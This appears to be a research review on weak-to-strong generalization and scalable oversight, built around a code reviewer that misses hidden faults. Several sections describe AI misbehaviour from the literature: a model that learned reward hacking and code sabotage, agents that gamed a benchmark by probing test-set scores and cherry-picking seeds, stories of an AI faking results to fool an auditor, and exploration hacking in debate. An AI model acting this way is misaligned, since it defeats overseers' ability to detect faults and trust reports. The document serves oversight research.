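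In one test, researchers trained linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. This closely resembles the division into easy and hard features, except that nobody sorted the cases by which features they contained. The student was only slightly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

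This matches the earlier calculation in which a linear student eventually fits the code reviewer's scores by using deleted tests alone. Shin and colleagues' linear student did learn to handle hard-only cases, but it trained on fewer than 100 cases, all with both features. The student in the science test had about 13,000 weak labels on cases of every kind.

The researchers also varied which labels were wrong in the language tasks while keeping the number of wrong labels fixed. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students quickly learned to reproduce the mistakes. When the wrong labels were random, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then began to copy the weak model's mistakes.

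In the most extreme test, every question was followed by a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, though the latter still helped on several tasks.

This resembles the case where the student can see the checkable sign. A deleted test is less obvious than a sentence stating the verdict, but a student can use either to predict every label. The good results on ordinary language tasks are therefore weak evidence about supervisors whose mistakes follow a simple, visible rule.

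### How much did the students already know?

PGR doesn't compare the trained student with the same model before training, so it can be positive even when weak labels made the student worse. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 90%, and the untrained student 80% when simply asked the questions. If training on weak labels lowers the student's score to 75%, its PGR is still one half.

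Hase and colleagues raised this problem with the measure and found that untrained strong models often did much better than trained weak ones. Burns and colleagues also found that, on many of seven representative language tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly labeled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

Burns and colleagues used images to test a student that had never seen the task. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labeled photographs for DINO, a newer model pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly, the student trained on AlexNet's labels 64.2%, and a version trained on true labels 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. DINO couldn't have memorized the answers in pretraining, but it may still have represented the categories clearly, since objects in photographs often look distinct. The test doesn't show whether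 weak labels also work when the student represents the categories less clearly.

Another result suggests that a weakly trained student's activations can contain evidence for the right answer even when the student answers wrongly. On a set of language tasks, the researchers used true labels to train a linear classifier that read a model's internal activations. It reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a version trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, but the researchers needed true labels to extract this evidence.

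### Easy training data and the limits of pretrained knowledge

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem with PGR by using the untrained model as their baseline, so their figure of 70% to 100% for easy training data measures only the improvement from training.

In many of the tests, the only training was a prompt with eight or ten easy examples. So few examples could hardly teach college physics, and the researchers concluded that the examples had mainly brought out knowledge from pretraining. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, in which case some of the apparent generalization would be memorization. People had also answered all of the test questions reliably, which isn't true of the questions for which developers most need this kind of generalization.

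Training on much easier questions helped less. When the researchers tested a 70-billion-parameter model on college science and mathematics, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the improvement, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

Training on easy data can also work better than training on hard data when the hard data has more labeling mistakes. In one comparison, 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, and models trained on the high-school questions did better on the college test. A developer may therefore get better results by leaving out cases the supervisor often mislabels, provided someone can identify those cases and the student already understands the harder task.

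*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one tenth of the difficulty range at a time and found much less transfer. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth improved on questions of similar difficulty, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. When the difficulty gap between training and test questions was large enough, some models did worse than before training.

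School grade and other human measures had little relation to how difficult the questions were for models. The strongest correlation, between difficulty and answer length in one mathematics dataset, was 0.56, and many correlations were close to zero.

In oversight, labels become unreliable on questions that are hard for people, so Hase and colleagues' measure of difficulty is in some ways the more relevant one. But their result may depend on questions that are hard for people and fairly easy for a pretrained model. This is the favorable case, in which the student already clearly represents a feature that the supervisor can't use. The newer result is a reason for caution about questions that are hard for both. The two studies also trained their models differently, which could account for some of the disagreement.

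### AI agents that search for better methods

Scores on weak-to-strong benchmarks have since risen far above those of 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student's main task was to judge which of two chatbot responses was better, much like the reward-modeling task on which Burns and colleagues' students had done poorly.

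Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the scores, so they were partly fitting the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best one. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the true label. However, the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, so these tricks don't explain the whole improvement.

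A method that had scored 0.78 brought no clear benefit at a larger scale. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it produced an improvement of half a point, within the noise. The method relied on the student's own preferences before training, and on this data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspected they had failed to draw out the model's knowledge, because they had tried only one simple way of prompting it.

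Several of the agents' other methods also rely heavily on what the student already knows. One, which scored 0.93, finds a direction in the student's activations that gives consistent answers when the two responses are swapped, then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it. This could be a very good way to use existing knowledge, but it isn't evidence that cases with both features taught the student something new.

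One of the methods, called "Overlap Density", scores each case on several signs that its weak label fits the student's internal representation, such as whether similar cases have the same label. It then trains the student on the highest-scoring half. Despite its name, it doesn't measure overlap density in Shin and colleagues' sense. The method reached a PGR of 0.75. Cases that the supervisor consistently mislabels could also score well, because similar hard-only changes would all have the label "harmless".

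### Supervisors that label unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike the data it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another. They then trained students on those labels and tested them on the new kind of data. The table shows some of their results, and its first row shows a test with no distribution shift.

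| Data the supervisor labeled | Supervisor | Student | Student trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like those in its training | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife images from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Medical images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
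| Conversations about harm, after training on helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% |

The first five rows show accuracy. The last shows how often another model preferred the trained model's responses.

The students on the wildlife and medical images did the tasks almost perfectly when trained on true labels, but gained very little from weak ones. In another test, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image distortion. A capable student can still fail when its supervisor has learned the wrong patterns from the data.

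The shift appeared to do less harm in the language tests. In every language test with shifted data, the student did at least slightly better than its supervisor. In the conversation test, the student recovered about 22% of the gap with the shift and 23% without it. But Jeon and colleagues note that students in the shifted language tests had more training data, which could have hidden some of the harm.

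Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. Training starts with the cases where they all agree. With three supervisors, RAVEN increased the share of the gap recovered from about 2% to 16% on the image tasks, and from 22% to 59% on the conversations about harm.

This works when at least one supervisor is more reliable than the others. In Jeon and colleagues' main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random seeds, and RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best one. But supervisors with the same blind spot would all label a hard-only change harmless, so RAVEN would include it among the agreed cases it trains on first.

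None of these tests separates hard-only cases from the rest, but they do show that a supervisor's success on familiar data poorly predicts how useful its labels will be on other data. For example, an easy feature that reveals danger in one company's code could be absent or misleading in another's.

### Misbehavior where the supervisor lacks knowledge

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined cases that closely resemble hard-only ones. They trained students to prefer harmless responses, then checked what happened when a second objective conflicted with harmlessness. Their models included GPT-2 and several larger open models.

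To find out what each model knew, they trained it on 4,000 correct labels and tested it on other cases. They counted a case as known if the model gave the correct answer a probability above 75%. A case that the student knew and the supervisor didn't is roughly a hard-only case, although the supervisor may have been unsure of the answer rather than wrong.

They then compared students trained only on the supervisor's labels with students that also had a second objective. In one version, this objective rewarded the student for preferring harmful responses. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since being as helpful as possible can conflict with avoiding harm.

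Some answers that were right without the conflict became wrong with it. The researchers' "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fell on cases known to the student but not to the supervisor. In almost all of their experiments, the score was above zero, and it rose as the gap between the models widened. Passing the labels through an intermediate model reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

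A second objective can therefore undo good generalization where nobody can notice. This may be because an unsure supervisor's preference is easy to reverse. If the supervisor gives the harmless response a probability of 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and halving them reverses the answer. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and halving them still leaves the harmless response favored by 9.5 to 1.

The score's name overstates what the experiment can show, because a student could make these mistakes without representing what its supervisor knows or intending to hide anything. The score also depends on how many cases fall into each group. If 40% of the student's originally correct answers were on cases that its supervisor didn't know, and the conflict made answers wrong at random, the score would be 40% even if the student had no particular tendency to misbehave on those cases. A stronger student knows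 more that its supervisor doesn't, so this alone could make the score rise as the gap between them widens.

The result matters for the code reviewer even without deception. A student might learn to recognize hidden faults and then lose that ability when the company also rewards it for approving changes quickly. The reviewer would see no change in how the student handles deleted tests.

### Measurement tampering

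*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides perhaps the most direct evidence from experiments with language models about checkable signs of danger. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something good has happened, but in some cases the measurements are misleading.

One dataset turns the diamond and vault into short computer programs. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault's contents or code, and three measurements then test for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. All three can be positive even when the diamond is gone. For example, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock after earlier code has altered the vault to fake the shine and name results.

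The student gets two sets of programs. In the trusted set, the programs are simple and the measurements are always right. The untrusted set contains more complicated programs and no true labels. The vault dataset has 20,000 untrusted programs in these proportions:

| What the measurements show | Share |
|---|---|
| All positive, with the diamond still there | 40% |
| All positive, with the diamond gone | 10% |
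| All negative | 35% |
| Some positive and some negative | 15% |

The task is to tell the first two groups apart. One method uses programs whose measurements contradict each other, for example because a trick fooled the hardness test but not the other two. People can check for such contradictions. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognize these programs, hoping that it would also detect tricks that fool every measurement.

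This method relies on programs in which a checkable sign of tampering occurs together with whatever internal evidence the model has of it. Programs with contradictory measurements have both, while programs that make all three measurements falsely positive have only the internal evidence. The method also doesn't train on untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive, so it avoids misleading labels on the cases it most needs to get right.

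The results varied by dataset:

- **Vault programs:** The method was one of four that beat the simple baselines. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a classifier trained on true labels.
- **Stories about an AI with a profit target:** In some stories, the AI fakes its results to fool an auditor. This method did best, but it was far from perfect.
- **Rules for editing text:** The method was notably better than the simple baselines but well short of a classifier trained on true labels.
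- **Programs that pass their tests:** The task was to find programs that pass every test but are still wrong. The simple baselines did better than this method, and nothing came close to a classifier trained on true labels.

In the last dataset's untrusted set, 45% of programs passed some tests and failed others, while only 5% passed every test despite being wrong. Contradictory results were therefore a common, checkable sign of error, but the faults that cause them may have little in common with the faults that every test misses. The models were also poor at the task, which may explain much of the failure.

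On the stories, some classifiers trained only on the trusted set ranked faked successes above real ones more often than the reverse. Their training labels were all correct, so they had learned something that predicted success in the simple stories but was misleading in the complicated ones.

The possibility that the models saw the answers in pretraining is less of a concern here than in most of the other experiments, especially for the vault programs, which the researchers generated from their own templates. But the researchers wrote the tricks themselves, and their models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Signs were also far more common than they might be in practice. The vault dataset had three programs with contradictory measurements for every two that fooled all the measurements, whereas only 2% of the dangerous transcripts in the earlier example had a sign.

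### From chat to agentic tasks

Supervisors can usually read a short conversation more easily than a long record of an agent's work. Developers might hope that safety training on conversations also improves behavior in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, reports a case in which weak supervision did not teach correct behavior. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't directly rewarded, including attempts to sabotage code.

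The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic ones. Someone who looked only at the chat results would have concluded that the training had worked.

This can happen even when the safety training contains no wrong labels. If the training covers only chats, "behave well" and "behave well in chats" both fit the data. A more varied set of safety prompts reduced the problem, which suggests that the training needs examples connecting the two settings. However, the study didn't vary the number of examples with both kinds of features, so it can't show how many would be enough. Its model had also learned to misbehave before the safety training began, and removing existing misbehavior may be harder than teaching good behavior from the start.

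*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) suggests that changing a problem's format can be a greater obstacle than moderately increasing its difficulty. The study trained models on 802 simpler problems and tested them on more complicated ones of the same form. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved the results. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the improvement was almost zero or negative, although a two-stage training plan produced significant transfer. These experiments tested ability rather than safety, but they give another reason not to treat success on easy cases in one format as evidence about hard cases in another.

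## How can co-occurrence be measured or increased?

A developer who hopes to teach a hard feature through both-feature cases needs to know how many of these cases the training data contains. The supervisor can't count them because it can't use the hard feature, so it can't tell a both-feature case from an easy-only one. Shin and colleagues estimated the number when they sorted their datasets by overlap density.

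### Detecting cases with both features

Their method needs weak labels but no true ones:

1. Record the supervisor's confidence in each case, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label.
2. Sort the cases by confidence and find the point where the pattern of scores shifts. Treat every case below that point as hard-only.
3. Compare each remaining case with all the hard-only cases, and keep its highest similarity as its overlap score.
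4. Find the point where the overlap scores shift. Treat cases above it as both-feature and cases below it as easy-only.

The reasoning is that a supervisor should be unsure about cases that lack the easy feature, and that cases with both features should resemble hard-only cases because they share the hard feature. After trying several measures of similarity, Shin and colleagues chose the angle between two cases' activations in the model's last layer.

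They prove that the method works in a simple model. If a hard-only case gives the supervisor nothing but zeros, its confidence is exactly 50%, the lowest possible, so step 2 makes no mistakes. For step 4, they assume that the cases in each group scatter around an average, with random noise of variance v in each of d dimensions. Let S be the squared length of the average hard feature. Both-feature cases then score S higher than easy-only ones on average, and the chance that a random both-feature case scores no higher than a random easy-only one is at most

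exp(−min[3S² / (16dv² + 18vS), S / (8v)])

With S = 100, v = 1 and 40 dimensions, this is about 5 in a million. With 4,000 dimensions instead, it is 63%, so the guarantee is useless. Language models' activations often have thousands of dimensions, so the method depends on the hard feature standing out strongly.

The proof also has two gaps. It compares each case with one random hard-only case, while the method takes the highest score over all hard-only cases. And if every dimension contains noise, the supervisor's confidence on hard-only cases won't be exactly 50%, so the two parts of the guarantee apply to slightly different data.

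### Choosing where to collect data

A developer may have several sources of unlabeled data and not know which has the most both-feature cases. Shin and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The developer draws one batch from each source, labels it with the supervisor and runs the detection method. In every later round, the next batch comes from the source with the highest value of

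share of both-feature cases found so far + √(2 log T / n)

where T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of batches already drawn from that source. The second term favors sources that the developer has rarely tried. With K sources, the expected gap between the best source's overlap density and the density of the collected data after t rounds is at most on the order of √(K log T / t).

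Suppose that 90% of cases in one source and 10% in another have both features, that detection is perfect, and that T is 25. The rule then draws 21 batches from the better source and 4 from the worse one, so about 77% of the collected cases have both features. Choosing sources at random would give about 50%.

Shin and colleagues ran this comparison on their 19 language datasets. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, the two they highlight, students trained on the selected data did better than students trained on randomly sampled data. They warn that the method won't always help, since it can't if both-feature cases are scarce or detection is poor. They used their own detection method to create the 90% and 10% sources, so the test shows that the selection rule works when detection works. In a separate test on synthetic data with five sources, the rule increasingly picked the source with 80% both-feature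 cases over the four with 20% or less.

### A supervisor that is confident and wrong

The detection method looks for cases where the supervisor is unsure. Oh and colleagues assume something similar in their theory, where the supervisor is right on exactly half of hard-only cases. But a well-hidden fault doesn't make the code reviewer unsure. The change looks like sound work, so the reviewer approves it just as confidently.

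In the example of a million transcripts, suppose the reviewer is 99% confident that each transcript without a checkable sign is safe, and 90% confident that each flagged transcript is dangerous. The reviewer is then least confident about the 1,019 flagged transcripts, so the method could classify all of them as hard-only, although they are the only ones in which the reviewer found a sign. The 980 dangerous transcripts without a sign would join the benign ones in the confident group. Step 3 would compare that group with the flagged transcripts, 98% of which are false alarms.

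Choosing sources by this estimate could make matters worse, because the developer would favor sources that confuse the reviewer over sources that contain hidden danger. Even with perfect detection, rarity is a problem because only 20 transcripts in a million have both features. Only about one in 500 batches of 100 transcripts would contain such a transcript, so the rule would have almost nothing to compare.

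### Estimating expansion from a sample

Lang and colleagues offer a more direct measurement. Their correction bound depends on c, which describes how well correctly labeled cases connect to mislabeled ones. Estimating c from a sample is difficult because a sample of movie reviews, for example, may contain no pair of paraphrases even if every review has many possible paraphrases.

They solved this by generating the neighbors. For each mislabeled review, they had GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence to include the word that would trigger the correct label, repeating until it succeeded. To get neighbors that the supervisor wouldn't label, they used a paraphrasing model and blocked it from writing "incredible" or "horrible".

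For example, suppose the supervisor caught 800 harmful changes and missed 200, and a student gets 90% of the 800 right. We generate a correctly labeled neighbor for each of the 200 missed changes. If 72% of those neighbors belong to the group the student gets right, the estimate for that group is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8.

The value of c is the lowest such ratio over all the groups that some possible student would single out, which is hard to find. The 800 changes have more than 10²⁴⁰ subsets. Checking that every subset expands is coNP-complete, so a subset that fails to expand can be verified quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for showing that none exists. Lang and colleagues leave open whether checking only the groups that students single out is easier.

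As a practical substitute, they train several students on different samples, calculate the ratio for each one, and keep the smallest. This can overestimate c, because a student they didn't train might single out a group that expands less. They also prove that, for a given family of groups, the estimate from a sample exceeds the true value by at most roughly √(complexity / n), where n is the number of sampled cases on the side that receives the neighbors. Halving this bound takes four times as many cases.

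Expansion can be very uneven. For unlabeled negative reviews, measured expansion was 0.98 toward mislabeled reviews but only 0.16 toward correctly labeled ones. This helps explain why the bound for the unlabeled negative reviews was so loose.

Two requirements make the method hard to use for dangerous behavior. It needs true labels to separate the supervisor's correct labels from its mistakes, so a developer would first have to find many harmful changes that the reviewer had approved. It also needs a way to turn a mislabeled case into a similar one that the supervisor labels correctly. This was simple when the supervisor looked for two words, but it takes more work when the similar case must be a program with the same fault and a visible sign of it.

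### What unlabeled data can't reveal

Both measurements are meant to need few true labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that some decisions are impossible without any true labels. They consider a developer who must decide how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors' labels when training a student.

Their example has three features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisors' answers are:

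- **Supervisor 1:** 2u + z + v
- **Supervisor 2:** −2u + z − v

The correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. Everything the developer can observe without true labels is the same in both worlds, including the cases, the supervisors' answers and the students trained on them. Working out the average squared errors gives:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
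| Student trained by supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained by supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In world A, supervisor 1 trains the better student, though that student is worse than its supervisor. In world B, the same is true of supervisor 2. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Each mixture has an error of 2 in the world where it is best and 3 in the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method that uses only unlabeled data can guarantee a lower error.

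One correct label without noise settles the matter here. If u and v are both 1, the correct answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B. More generally, with m supervisors and n correct labels on randomly chosen cases, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

(m − 1) × V / n

where V is an upper limit on the average squared label for any case. With two supervisors, V = 2.25 and 100 correct labels, the extra error is at most 0.0225, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. The cost doesn't depend on how many features the student has, because the labels only need to settle the choice among supervisors.

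Deciding whether each student would improve on its supervisor can take more labels. In simulations where all these decisions depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 labels were enough for 90% reliability, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When the decisions depended on unrelated quantities, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

These results cover linear students and squared error, and all the experiments used synthetic data. A fine-tuned language model could behave differently. But Li and Cai identify a problem that is likely to be more general. Comparing supervisors reveals only where they differ, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

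Random sampling can also miss the most important cases. In Li and Cai's analysis, a kind of case that makes up a share p of the data contributes to the extra error in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n random labels include none of that kind. Careful sabotage appeared in 100 of the million transcripts, so a thousand random labels would have a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 labels.

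### Letting the supervisor abstain

The simplest fix is to stop training on labels the supervisor has no basis for. The code reviewer can't pick out the changes it would wrongly approve, but it can abstain on every change it doesn't flag. The hidden faults are then no longer mislabeled "harmless", and the student can extend what it learns from the flagged changes.

For the million transcripts, this removes all 980 wrong labels on dangerous work. It also removes every correct label on benign work, leaving only the 999 false alarms, so the error rate among benign transcripts that still have labels rises from 0.1% to 100%. A student trained on these labels alone would label every transcript dangerous.

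Engineers could restore the balance by carefully checking some unflagged transcripts. If they checked 5,000 at random, they would find about 4,995 benign ones, and the false alarms would fall to 17% of the labels on benign work, which is below the limit of one half in Lang and colleagues' bounds.

They could also investigate all 1,019 flagged transcripts, which would be especially useful if the student can see the sign. Every one of these transcripts has the sign, so the student has to find some other difference between the 20 dangerous ones and the 999 false alarms. However, that difference might be another easy feature, such as whether a deleted test was obsolete, and 20 examples may be too few to teach a complicated rule.

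The best evidence for abstention is still the movie-review experiment, where the student did well even though the supervisor abstained on most reviews. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes a related approach, using a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. The classifier was trained on one set of science questions and also worked, to a degree, on reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and mathematics. Such a classifier could help a developer decide which weak labels to ignore. But a student may know that a fault exists and still answer as the reviewer would.

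The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that letting AI systems abstain removes the difficult cases they skip from training. In its research agenda, AISI calls for methods that let a system skip unsafe or uncertain cases while the overseer still learns as much as possible, with a limit on total harm from mistakes. It also calls for "selective" versions of debate and consistency training, in which only some cases would be judged.

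### Building cases with known faults

Developers can also create the missing cases by inserting faults into sound changes and deleting a needed test from some of them. They would then know the true label of each case.

Adding signs and letting the reviewer label the changes helps only a student that can't see the signs. In the earlier set of 1,000 changes, the reviewer flagged 25% of those with a hidden fault and 8% of the others. If developers add 400 changes that each have a hidden fault and a deleted test, the flag rate for faulty changes rises to 62.5%, and a student that can't see deletions no longer needs rebalancing. A student that sees deletions gains nothing, because deletions still predict every flag.

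That student needs correct labels on cases where only the sign or only the fault is present. Developers could build 500 changes with a hidden fault and 500 without, and delete a test in half of each group. In the changes without a fault, the deleted test would be obsolete. Deletions would then be equally common in harmful and harmless changes, so only the fault would predict the label.

If the student also trains on the reviewer's labels, the 300 faulty changes that the reviewer approved still count against the correct rule, and they outnumber the 250 constructed changes with a fault and no deletion. Developers would have to build more of these constructed changes, give them extra weight, or have the reviewer abstain.

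Constructed pairs are also useful for measurement. Two changes with the same fault, one with a sign and one without, are the kind of neighbors that Lang and colleagues had to generate with paraphrases. A developer could train the student on the version with the sign, then test whether it recognizes the fault in the version without the sign.

The main weakness of having engineers insert faults is that the faults may be unrealistic, so a student could learn to recognize them and still miss those an agent would produce. Some classifiers in the measurement-tampering experiments failed in a similar way on stories more complicated than their training data. Shin and colleagues' synthetic test avoided this problem because the added cases came from the same distribution as the test cases.

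AISI proposes two ways to get more realistic material. The first is to search for "bad contexts", inputs that would lead a model to behave maliciously, and use them to build training data that resembles real deployment. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the plans of AISI's alignment team, Jacob Pfau says that finding such inputs efficiently seems to require tools that examine the model's internals. The second, from UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, is to adapt for reward models a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues had teams of researchers compete to detect misalignment in a model that others had deliberately made misaligned. The new exercise would test whether a deliberately planted blind spot in a reward model can escape notice.

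### Buying expert labels

An expert with enough time may find a fault that an ordinary reviewer would miss. The expert's label then corrects the reviewer's mistake without relying on co-occurrence.

The number of investigations needed to find one dangerous transcript depends on how the developer chooses which transcripts to investigate. Experts need about 1,020 if they choose unflagged transcripts at random. They need about 51 if they choose flagged transcripts, but this finds only danger that came with a sign. A student that has learned something about danger could reduce the number by ranking the unflagged transcripts. If transcripts at the top of its ranking were dangerous ten times as often as the average unflagged transcript, experts would need about 100 investigations. However, they would still miss any kind of danger that the student ranks low.

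An engineer who verifies physical AI systems suggested a partial answer in a comment on the published summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Developers could list the kinds of situation that matter and measure whether their checks have covered each one, so that coverage doesn't depend on chance. The engineer conceded that this can't prove the list is complete, because the search for missing kinds never ends.

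Labeling examples from across the range of difficulty is also safer than labeling only the hardest cases, because training on hard questions doesn't reliably improve performance on easy ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found this pattern across model families and sizes, which suggests that using a larger student won't solve the problem by itself.

Buying expert labels replaces the supervisor with a stronger one, but some features will still be hard for the expert. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that research on tasks such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that an AI is safe will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents do the work.

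### Making hidden faults checkable

Assisted oversight aims to help the same reviewer see more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. One debater might claim that a change hides a fault and point to an input that makes the program fail. The reviewer can run the program on that input without understanding the whole change. The failure is a sign of the fault that the reviewer can check, so a change that had only the hard feature now has the easy one too.

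If debates exposed 500 of the 980 dangerous transcripts that the reviewer had missed, the reviewer would catch 520 of the 1,000. That would bring its error rate on dangerous transcripts below one half, as Lang and colleagues' bounds require. The student would need to see the transcripts without the debates, or it could learn to flag a transcript only after a debater's accusation.

According to Pfau, researchers making a safety argument based on debate would have to show that every equilibrium of the debate game is honest, meaning that both debaters tell the truth whenever neither can do better by changing its strategy. They would also need evidence that training had reached an equilibrium. A model could prevent training from reaching one by avoiding behavior that would otherwise be reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking.

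Obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a flaw nobody can locate, are a known problem for debate. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, changes which side has to break a claim into smaller ones. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about how stable the arguments are. The guarantee also covers honesty in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and AISI asks how to limit what a system could do in the rest. If ε were 0.1%, a million transcripts could include 1,000 failures, as many as there were dangerous transcripts to begin with.

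UK AISI also asks whether there are simpler signs. People can often judge whether an expert is trustworthy from the tone or confidence of a message, even when they can't follow its content. Developers might find similar signals in AI models, perhaps using tools that read the models' internals. Such a signal would be a new easy feature, as long as nobody trained the agent against it.

UK AISI already provides some practical help. In October 2026, it released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their conclusions against the transcript. In February 2026, AISI's Alignment Project announced funding for its first 60 research projects, and the project's total funding reached £27 million.

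### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training fine-tunes a model to give consistent answers to related questions, often without human labels. For the code reviewer, developers could take a change with both features, restore the deleted test, and penalize the student for answering differently about the two versions. This directly encourages the robustness that Lang and colleagues' theory requires.

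Consistency alone doesn't determine which answer the student learns. In the set of 1,000 changes, a student that ignores deletions must give the same answer to all 400 changes with a hidden fault. The reviewer labeled 100 of them harmful and 300 harmless, so the student fits the labels best by labeling them all harmless.

The outcome changes if the reviewer abstains on unflagged changes and engineers certify 100 sound ones as harmless. The rule "harmful if it hides a fault" then contradicts only 50 labels, compared with 100 for calling everything harmful and 150 for calling everything harmless. Those 50 labels are on changes whose only problem is the deleted test, which the reviewer already catches. Consistency training therefore works much better with abstention than with the reviewer's full set of labels.

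The evidence for consistency methods is mixed. UK AISI reports that a 2025 method by Wen and colleagues nearly matched training on human labels. The method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and where each is easy to predict from the rest. But AISI also notes that consistency methods often provided no useful signal when Burns and colleagues tried them on reward models. A student that imitates the reviewer could also pass many consistency checks, because labeling answers by whether the reviewer would object is a consistent rule too.

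AISI's open questions concern the cases where consistency training matters most. Current methods work on short problems with obvious variants, such as a statement and its contrapositive. On a long agent task, the model would have to discover which other questions its answer must agree with, and nobody knows whether checking any fixed number of them would be enough. AISI also asks whether consistency training can correct a model that is misaligned from the start, since the method relies on the model's own judgments to decide which answers belong together.
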